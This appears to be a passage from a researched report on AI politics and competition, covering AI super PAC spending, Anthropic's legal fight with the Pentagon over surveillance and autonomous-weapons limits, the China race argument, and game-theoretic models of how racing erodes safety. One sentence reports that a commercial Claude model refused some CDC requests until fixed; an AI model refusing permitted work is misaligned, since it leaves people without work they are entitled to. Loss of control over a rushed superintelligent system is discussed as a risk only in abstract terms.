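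The two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million for or against one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a New York state legislator, wrote the RAISE Act, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. When he ran for Congress, Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent more than $8 million against him, according to Scripps News. If that was nearly all Leading the Future spent on the race, the Public First network spent more supporting him than Leading the Future spent opposing him. Bores, who lost in June, told The Intercept that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

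Both networks became more cautious after that. By late October only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to closely contested general-election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million in cash. Observers told Sledge that the industry had noticed how much voters disliked data centres and feared for their jobs. Leading the Future also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, so public records show the size of the spending better than who received it. A watchdog has alleged that this arrangement broke disclosure rules.

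It is unclear whether such money changes election results. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) found that the side with more outside money won 230 of 332 two-candidate races, or 69%. That figure overstates the effect of money because donors often back likely winners. In the autumn, Leading the Future spent mostly in safe seats, where it could hardly affect who won but might earn the winner's goodwill. The new Congress has yet to vote on overriding state AI laws, so it is too early to tell what either network's spending has achieved.

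### The risk of retaliation

Anthropic told investors in its S-1 that its political activity could hurt its business, writing that its positions "have attracted, and may continue to attract, criticism from influential political figures". *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the risks Anthropic described, including investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment over government contracts and staff visas. Anthropic still expects to continue its advocacy.

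In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Defense Department labelled the company a risk to the military supply chain. A federal court in California ruled in August that the label was unlawful retaliation, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, but litigation continues. Government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, so losing them would matter mainly if it scared off other customers.

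In June, a Commerce Department order did more immediate damage by restricting exports of two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to every country. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that Anthropic switched both off for all its customers, including Americans, to be sure of complying. The department later lifted the restrictions, and the models became available again. This is a rare case of a government decision demonstrably changing when customers could use a frontier model, in this case by delaying access. Officials could have had security reasons for restricting such capable models, so the order doesn't prove retaliation. But a developer that expects such orders to fall mainly on the government's critics has a reason to keep quiet about safety, and perhaps to release a model while relations are good.

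## Defence contracts and the argument from rivalry with China

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses of its models. By July 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all had agreements with the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. By March 2026, Anthropic was suing the department.

### How developers came to take military work

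In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let its contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke international norms. The Pentagon continued the programme with other suppliers, including Palantir, so Google's withdrawal mostly changed who did the work.

When OpenAI dropped its ban on military uses, it still forbade customers to develop weapons with its models. It said it wanted to allow projects such as the cybersecurity tools it was building with DARPA, a Pentagon research agency. That November, Anthropic began offering Claude to defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir and Amazon, and Meta opened its Llama models to the American military. In December, OpenAI agreed to work with the weapons maker Anduril on defences against drones.

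Google removed its pledge in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika explained the decision in a blog post by saying that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. This is fairly direct evidence that rivalry helped loosen a safety commitment, because Google cited that rivalry at the time. But Google also wanted to sell cloud services to the military, and competition between nations is a more respectable reason to give in public than sales.

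That summer the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each, first with OpenAI and then with Anthropic, Google and xAI.

### What a defence contract brings

The agreement ran for two years and had a ceiling of $200 million, which equals about 1.2% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Spread evenly, the full sum would have brought in $25 million a quarter, or 0.15% of the third-quarter figure, which is too little to make a developer of this size rush a model.

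Military work has other attractions. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to get a Top Secret facility clearance, which allows a company to support classified projects. A competitor that starts later may have to wait as long, so the clearance protects companies that already hold one from new competition. Approval to handle sensitive government data may also reassure customers such as banks and hospitals.

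A supplier that works closely with officials can learn what they want before they invite bids and perhaps influence the requirements. It can also hire people who know how the department buys. Caroline Zier, a former deputy chief of staff to the defense secretary, now leads OpenAI's national security strategic initiatives, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

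The Pentagon also favours suppliers that deliver new models quickly. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he wanted the newest models in military use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. Delivering that quickly might leave developers less time to test the military version, but the rule gives them no incentive to release a model to the public sooner.

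In June 2025, four current and former technology executives joined the Army Reserve as lieutenant colonels in a new unit, Detachment 201. They were Andrew Bosworth of Meta; Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's product chief; Shyam Sankar of Palantir; and Bob McGrew, a former research chief at OpenAI. They were to advise the Army on technology for about 120 hours a year, and the Army said they would stay out of matters involving their own companies. That rule helps with individual contracts but doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because an officer who persuades the Army to buy more AI helps his employer without mentioning it. Two weeks before the officers joined, Meta had announced that it would build headsets for soldiers with Anduril. Nobody has shown that the commissions changed a purchase or a release date.

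### Anthropic refuses two uses

Most of what the public knows about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon comes from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). By 2025 the military was using Claude Gov, a special version of Anthropic's Claude model. Anthropic let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but forbade its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a person deciding.

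In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff, and told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei wrote to officials that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare. On surveillance, he argued that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible. For example, a government might lawfully buy location records from data brokers. An analyst would need a long time to piece together one person's life from them, but an AI system could do it for millions of people.

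On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and called his concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later noted that Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

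Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump issued his government-wide ban, which gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase Claude out. Hegseth went further, announcing that no company that did business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, his order would have cut Anthropic off from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell it compute and also work for the Pentagon.

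The formal decision of 3 March was narrower. It barred Claude only from the Pentagon's own systems and from contractors' work on those systems. On 4 March Emil Michael, the official who had written the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. On 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts, because Hegseth had relied on two laws.

### Two courts, two answers

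Both courts accepted that Anthropic had no plan to sabotage anything. They reached different results partly because the laws define a supply-chain risk differently, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains.

| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk covered | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system | Any person may manipulate a product so that it fails |
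| Bad intent needed? | Yes | No, according to two of three judges |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 25 September 2026 |

The courts also disagreed about motive. Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance", and Michael's memo attributed a rise in its risk level partly to its hostility in the press. The appeals court's majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because it refused a contract term, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Each explanation seems to fit a different measure. A worry about software failing in battle could justify keeping Claude out of military systems, but it can't explain why an Army boot supplier should stop using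 Claude for its accounts.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The label under the 2018 law stands in the meantime. Lin blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's wider boycott, so other agencies can buy Claude and defence contractors can use it outside their Pentagon work.

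### The government's case

Officials believe that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the armed forces fight. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that work without human involvement (quoted by WFMD). On this view, Anthropic's bans prevented nothing the Pentagon planned to do, but they let a private company judge borderline cases during a war. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception.

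The Pentagon also doubted that Claude would keep working when soldiers needed it. In January 2026 an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about using Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that this raised concern that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company didn't object to that use. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic fixed the problem.

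Anthropic cannot see, change or switch off a model once the military has installed it, and the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could. But Anthropic trains every new version, and the appeals court's majority reasoned that the Pentagon couldn't use an old one forever. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from a think tank close to Trump, similarly criticised Lin for discounting the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

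This is a good argument for buying from another company. Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to do so, and Amodei had offered to help. The argument is weaker as a reason to treat Anthropic as uniquely dangerous, because OpenAI and Google also train new versions of their own models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models whose inner workings nobody can inspect.

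Michael has since described Anthropic's terms more broadly, telling CNBC in November that they ruled out managing a battlefield and developing weapons, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). If his description is accurate, the two sides disagreed about more than the two bans described in Lin's order.

### What the refusal cost

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. In a leaked memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". OpenAI says its contracts forbid the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance or for directing autonomous weapons. These limits seem similar to the ones Anthropic wanted. Perhaps the Pentagon objected less to the limits than to Anthropic's public stand, or perhaps OpenAI's wording leaves officials more room to decide what counts as a violation. Outsiders would need to see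 the full contracts to know which explanation is right.

The punishment could have been expensive for Anthropic, though the lost contract itself mattered little. The company told Lin's court that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if they took full effect. Even a $2 billion loss would be 20 times the $100 million a year that the Pentagon agreement could have brought in. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

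Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic says the label has already cost it billions in lost business. Lin's order records only a forecast of such losses. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, just after the government acted, so any damage was small compared with its growth. But on 26 March Lin suspended the measures she was reviewing, so that growth can't show what the full boycott would have done.

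Anthropic acknowledged in its S-1 that the dispute could still lead customers to delay purchases, according to Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that contractors that rely on Claude for government work still face legal risk and disruption.

Claude's quality seems to have limited the damage. CNBC reported that the military used it in the Iran war even after talks had collapsed. In December, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026), Anthropic made its cybersecurity model Claude Mythos 5.2 available to approved government security teams through Amazon's government cloud. Organisations in an earlier trial had reported at least 129,000 confirmed software flaws in four months. Officials who need that ability have a reason to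 keep dealing with Anthropic. But the Pentagon could replace Claude for other work. In September, Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had nearly finished doing so on its classified systems.

Google lost a contract over Maven in 2018, but the government didn't try to drive away its other customers. Anthropic's experience gives the next developer much more reason to accept the Pentagon's demands. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented from the appeals ruling, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Seventeen former national security officials told the court that no company could keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to that designation (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic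 Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

Hegseth's threat was more believable because he could exclude Anthropic and still buy a frontier model from a willing rival. If all four developers had insisted on the same two limits, he would have had to accept them, force a company to comply or go without a frontier model. Congress could also make it safer for companies to refuse. A defence bill under discussion in July would stop the Pentagon from labelling an American company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026).

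The dispute was about how the military may use models, not how soon developers train them. It shows that the government can make one kind of safeguard very costly. It doesn't show whether the government would punish a developer for a long delay, though officials who see AI as a contest with China might want to.

### The argument that China would take the lead

People who oppose slowing AI development often say that China would overtake the United States. This is a good reason to hurry only if four things are true. Being ahead in AI must bring a large and lasting advantage. Chinese developers must be close enough to catch up during the delay, and they must keep going while American developers wait. Finally, the harm from a Chinese lead must be worse than the extra danger from moving fast.

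The argument has powerful supporters. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) traces it through American politics. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China proposed a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. Trump has said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg called for measures to speed up American innovation and slow the country's rivals.

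People who cite competition with China tend to use it to support policies they already want. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that America could lose to China unless the law let developers train on copyrighted work, which would also save OpenAI from lawsuits and licence fees. Amodei wants strict limits on chip exports to China, which would also hold back companies that undercut Anthropic's prices. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says selling chips to China keeps its developers dependent on American technology, and Nvidia would earn money from those sales. The former officials who backed Anthropic in court argued that excluding Claude would weaken the country against China. Their interests don't prove any of them wrong, but they can't all be right about what competition with China requires.

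The government's behaviour is also hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the argument. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chips, which are powerful enough to train large models, to approved Chinese customers. An administration that thought every month of America's lead was vital would probably not have allowed the sales unless it believed Huang's argument about dependence.

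### How close are Chinese developers, and what do they want?

Estimates of the American lead over China are fairly consistent. Early in 2026 Epoch AI calculated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Anthropic now puts its lead over the big Chinese developers at six to 12 months (Dima, 2026, *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială*). Anthropic has a stake in this estimate, since a large lead helps to justify its six-week delay and a small one helps to justify export controls. In January 2026 the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models gave Chinese companies less than a 20% chance of overtaking the leading American developers within three to five years.

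If Anthropic's estimate is right, a single six-week delay uses up 12% to 23% of its lead. Anthropic plans to apply the delay to each new model until January and then review it. If it kept the policy after the review and trained four models a year one after another, the delays would total 24 weeks a year, enough to erase most of a six-month lead. Anthropic would lose less of its lead if teams could prepare one model while another waited.

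Delaying a new Claude model might also slow the Chinese companies. If they train partly on Claude's answers, as Anthropic alleges, they would have less to copy until the model came out. The delay would slow them less if they could learn from a newer OpenAI model instead, and it wouldn't affect the progress they make on their own.

The leading Chinese companies want to build very powerful AI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's goal was AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in 2025 that his company was aiming for superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. Both companies depend on scarce chips. Liang said that DeepSeek's problem was the American embargo on advanced chips and had never been money.

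The Chinese government's published plans emphasise using AI more than reaching superintelligence first. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set a target of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027. Rendall and his co-authors conclude that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Public plans are limited evidence, because a government could hide a crash programme or start one if it thought the Americans were close. But a frontier training run needs so many chips and so much electricity that it would be hard to hide completely.

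Rendall and colleagues object to racing even if China wants to win, for three reasons. The United States might lose anyway. Fear of falling behind could lead one side to start a war or to hand decisions about nuclear weapons to AI systems. And both countries could lose control of a superintelligent system that either had built in a hurry. The third reason matters most for judging a delay, because winning the race is worth little if nobody can control the resulting system. People who think loss of control is very unlikely will give this reason less weight and may reasonably prefer the risks of moving quickly.

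The argument about China applies better to a long halt across the whole American industry than to one company's delay. If every American developer stopped for a year, Chinese developers that carried on could catch up or move ahead. This is one reason supporters of a long pause want China to take part. The two governments agreed in September to hold talks on AI. Dima notes that the main American developers are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic alone waits too long, OpenAI or Google will probably overtake it before any Chinese company does, and the United States will still be ahead.

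## How the number of rivals and the size of the prize affect safety

People who want to hurry to beat China or a domestic competitor often assume that a developer does better by rushing, no matter what its rivals do. In game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others choose, this assumption holds when rushing is fairly safe and coming first is worth a lot, but fails when rushing is dangerous enough.

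### Two companies and one prize

Suppose two equally capable companies compete for a prize worth 100, and the loser gets nothing. If both take care, no disaster happens and each has an even chance of winning, so each expects 50. If only one rushes, it has a probability q of causing a disaster that destroys the prize for both, and otherwise it wins 80% of the time. The rusher then expects 80 × (1 − q) and its careful rival expects 20 × (1 − q). If both rush, their chances are even again, but the probability of disaster rises to Q, so each expects 50 × (1 − Q).

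| q | Q | Both take care | Lone rusher | Its careful rival | Both rush |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 50 each | 64 | 16 | 35 each |
| 45% | 60% | 50 each | 44 | 11 | 20 each |
| 45% | 85% | 50 each | 44 | 11 | 7.5 each |

The top row describes a prisoner's dilemma. Rushing raises a company's payoff from 50 to 64 if its rival takes care, and from 16 to 35 if its rival rushes. Both companies therefore rush and get 35 each, although each would have got 50 if both had taken care. Both rushing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither company can gain by changing its choice alone.

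The middle row is a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them could leave to catch a hare. Rushing now lowers a company's payoff from 50 to 44 if its rival is careful, but taking care lowers it from 20 to 11 if its rival rushes. Each company does best by doing whatever the other does, so mutual care and mutual rushing are both equilibria. With these numbers, a company should take care only if it is at least 60% sure that its rival will too.

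In the bottom row, care pays whatever the rival does, and the companies don't need an agreement.

Rushing against a careful rival is worthwhile only if q is below 37.5%. If a lone rusher won 60% of the time instead of 80%, the threshold would fall to about 17%. If the lone rusher still won 80% of the time but the runner-up earned 60 rather than nothing, the threshold would fall to 13%, because a company that earns well in second place has less reason to rush.

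Doubling the prize has no effect in this example, because a disaster destroys only the prize. But a bigger prize encourages rushing when companies have something else to lose. Suppose a disaster also costs each company 100 that it already has, such as its existing business. Rushing against a careful rival then pays only if q is below 17%. If the prize grows to 1,000 while the existing business stays at 100, the threshold rises to 33%.

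### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) rejects the view that the race to AGI is a prisoner's dilemma. In that view, a country scores 4 if it alone races, 3 if nobody races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. The scores only rank the outcomes. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which the two sabotage each other even though cooperation would bring more economic growth. The rivalry gets worse when repeated dealings and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike are added to the model.

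People who hold this view think AGI would let its owner dominate everyone else, so racing alone is the best outcome and being left behind is the worst. They also doubt an agreement could last. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country could too easily break out of an arms-control deal and win, and he called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful" (quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*).

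That essay, by a philosophy teacher, replies that the race is a prisoner's dilemma only if the risk of catastrophe is low. Suppose a country scores 0 if nobody builds superintelligence, 1 if it builds it successfully and −9 if the attempt ends in catastrophe. If its rival is waiting, the country does better by building only if the risk is below 10%. If catastrophe scores −99, the risk has to be below 1%. Above those levels the game becomes a stag hunt, in which each country prefers to wait if the other does. The harm from losing the race doesn't affect these thresholds, because a country that builds alone has no one to lose to. It does matter if the country doubts that its rival is waiting, so even in a stag hunt the two sides need ways to check on each other.

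Logic alone cannot settle whether winning is worth the risk, because the answer depends on how someone rates the risk and the reward. An executive who expects AI to cure ageing within his lifetime may value winning so highly that a 10% risk looks acceptable. Two executives can therefore look at the same facts and disagree about the incentives they face.

Developers' own statements also don't settle whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too, and answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Both remarks fit either game, since in both everyone prefers mutual care to mutual rushing. The games differ in whether a company would break a pause that everyone else was keeping, and neither man was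 asked about that. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which quotes the exchange, finds that either game can arise, depending on how large the risk is relative to the profit from going further.

### The case against racing to AGI

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum challenge the claim that racing serves a country's own interests. They first present the best arguments for racing. Earlier AGI would bring cures and economic growth sooner. Safety researchers may need advanced models to study and to help with their work, so slowing AI down could slow safety research too. And if AI systems start to improve themselves, a small lead could quickly become a huge one.

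Their main reply, which Rendall and colleagues also make, is that racing also endangers the winner, through war or loss of control over the AI. They add that someone could seize control of a system that works as intended, and that rapid change could bring down institutions one after another or lead people to gradually hand over decisions to AI until they could no longer take them back. These dangers rest on different assumptions, so someone who dismisses one still has reason to worry about the others. If together they lower the value of racing alone from 4 to below 3, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt.

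They also doubt that the first country to build AGI could dominate the rest. According to another RAND report, rivals might invest and imitate until the lead disappeared, as with earlier technologies, or AGI might be different enough for the leader to stay ahead permanently. If leads fade, a country gains less by racing while others hold back and has less to fear from coming second.

The payoff table treats the rival's choice as fixed, but a country that announces a race makes its rival more likely to race too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may make sense against an opponent that is certain to race, but they don't think any opponent is certain to. They argue that cooperation and careful deterrence can make an opponent less likely to race.

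The argument about safety research is probably the hardest to answer, because nobody knows how much researchers can learn from today's models about much stronger ones. But the argument supports building a more advanced model to study, not building its successor before anyone has finished studying it.

Rendall and colleagues point out that races favour careless developers, because it is quicker to build AGI without making it safe. In the example of two companies, if only one rushes, it beats its careful rival four times out of five. That is a good reason not to start a race, but it also explains why a careful developer may feel obliged to hurry when it sees a reckless one pulling ahead.

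### Enmity, numbers and knowledge of rivals

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race. In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

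A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity therefore represents the size of the prize, because it equals the gap in score between winning and losing to a rival. The maximum skill level, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When μ is small, the teams are almost equally skilled, so a slight cut in safety can decide the race.

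Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount d raises a team's chance of winning by d/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The cut also makes the team's AI more dangerous, but this matters only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n, so the expected loss is d/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). Two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1 would choose s = 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster.

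Teams that know more behave differently. In the formulas below, k stands for e(n − 1) + 1, x is the winning team's capability, and Δ is the leader's capability advantage over the runner-up.

| What each team knows | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en) if μ < en; otherwise 0 |
| Its own capability | x/k | 1 − nμ/[(n + 1)k] if μ < k; otherwise kⁿ/[(n + 1)μⁿ] |
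| Everyone's capability | Δ/e | 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] if μ < e; otherwise the same plus (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)μⁿ] |

When every team knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level is limited by the runner-up's incentive to overtake it. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and e = 1, so the runner-up places no value on a rival's success. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up would choose just under 0.2 and win. The leader has to lower its safety level to 0.3 to make overtaking not worthwhile. With e = 0.5, it could stay at 0.6.

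The next table applies the formulas with μ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk whenever the risk is above zero. With five teams and e = 0.1, the risk falls to 3% if teams know only their own capability and 12% if they know everyone's. The model's risk is therefore highest when people see a rival's victory as almost as bad as the end of the world. Aschenbrenner, who wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake", would be near e = 1. Someone who expects to live reasonably well after a competitor succeeds should have a much lower e.

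More teams usually raise the risk, but they can lower it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams gamble on safety, and the best of many teams is unlikely to be weak. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk falls from 3% for two teams to 1.3% for five.

Knowledge of capabilities tends to make the race more dangerous. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that learns its rival is close has to give up safety to stay ahead. Still, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 1, knowing everyone's lowers the probability of disaster from 56% to 42%.

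This doesn't mean that real developers should hide their progress, because each team in the model chooses once and can't respond to what the others do. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model companies that can change speed as they go, and find that secrecy makes mutual restraint harder to keep up. Real developers also release products and publish test results, so they can't realistically keep their rivals completely ignorant of their progress.

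### Splitting the same resources among more firms

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) treat safety as a budget decision in which each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. If a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, the industry spends more of it on speed, and AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives.

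A simpler example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Several identical firms have equal budgets, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total spending on speed. If the winner spent 20% of its budget on speed, its AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 100 and the losers get nothing. If there is one, every firm loses 100.

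If a firm with one rival spends 10% more on speed, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 52.4%, a relative gain of about 5%. With nine rivals, its chance rises from 10% to 10.9%, a relative gain of about 9%. The extra spending also makes the firm's own AI more dangerous, but that danger matters only if the firm wins, so relative to the chance of winning, it doesn't become a stronger deterrent as rivals are added. In equilibrium, each of n firms spends a fraction (n − 1)/(3n − 1) of its budget on speed, which rises with n.

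| Firms | Spending on speed, and chance of catastrophe | Expected value to each firm | Value to a firm that drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | −20 |
| 4 | 27% | −9 | −25 |
| 5 | 29% | −14 | −27 |

With more than three firms, each would be better off if nobody ever built AGI. They race anyway because a firm that dropped out would still suffer any catastrophe but could no longer win the prize. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find a similar critical market size in their own model. Firms expect to gain from AGI below that size, but above it they race even though AGI's expected value to them is negative. Dziuda explained that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins" (quoted in UChicago Harris, 2026).

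This would explain why an executive can warn that AI might kill everyone while spending billions of dollars building it. It would also explain why a developer might sincerely want industry-wide regulation, which would relieve it of the pressure to match its rivals. But the model doesn't show that today's developers are in this position, and an executive who thought the risk was small would also keep building.

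*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different argument. If a catastrophe would harm a company equally whether it or its rival went first, that harm doesn't affect the company's choice, so even a much worse catastrophe wouldn't deter it from going first. This holds only if the rival's AI is about as dangerous as the company's own. It doesn't hold in the table of two companies, because a company that rushes against a careful rival creates a danger that wouldn't otherwise exist.

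In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. When there are few, more resources can make a catastrophe less likely, because firms can do more safety work as well as move faster. Above the critical market size, more resources make a catastrophe more likely. A limit on compute could therefore raise the risk of catastrophe in an industry with few developers. The model also provides a case for mergers in some circumstances, and for cautious developers run by governments. If one firm can convince its rivals that it will spend more on safety, they should slow down too.

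The assumption of a fixed pool is only partly realistic. SpaceX rents chips to Anthropic that it could have used for Grok, so compute that one developer gives up can go to a competitor. But a new developer can attract investors who would not have funded the existing ones. In that case, the industry might spend more on safety in total even as safety's share of the budget fell.

### What patent races leave out

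Economists studied races to invent things long before they studied AI. In Glenn Loury's 1979 model, each firm makes one investment at the start, and a larger investment gives it a better chance of succeeding in any given month. When there are more rivals, each firm invests less because it is less likely to win, but total effort grows and the discovery comes sooner. A year later, Tom Lee and Louis Wilde changed one assumption, so that firms pay running costs until one of them succeeds. In their model, more rivals lead each firm to spend more, partly because the race ends sooner and firms pay those costs for less time.

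In these models, racing wastes money because several firms pay for research that only one of them can patent, but the public still benefits from an early invention. Fudenberg and Koh point out that the models leave out a disaster that the research itself could cause and that would hit every firm. Once a model includes such a disaster, the earlier invention that competition brings can be harmful rather than beneficial.

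In later models, firms can watch each other's progress. A follower that falls far enough behind may give up, and the leader can then relax, so rivals compete hardest when they are close together. Armstrong and his co-authors find that a close race is also less safe when every team knows everyone's capability, because the leader can take more care as its lead grows. The leading American developers are often only a few months apart, which is close to the worst case in both kinds of model.

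But competition doesn't always speed up innovation. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow observed that a monopolist's new product partly replaces its own old one. If it earns 60 now and would earn 100 with the new product, it gains only 40 from innovating, while a newcomer would gain the full 100. Google kept its language models from the general public until ChatGPT appeared, which fits Arrow's argument, although Google may also have worried about embarrassing mistakes. In 2005 Philippe Aghion and colleagues found that British companies patented more as competition increased up to a point, and less beyond it. Aghion's team reasoned that close rivals innovate to escape competition, while laggards in a very competitive industry see little profit in catching up.

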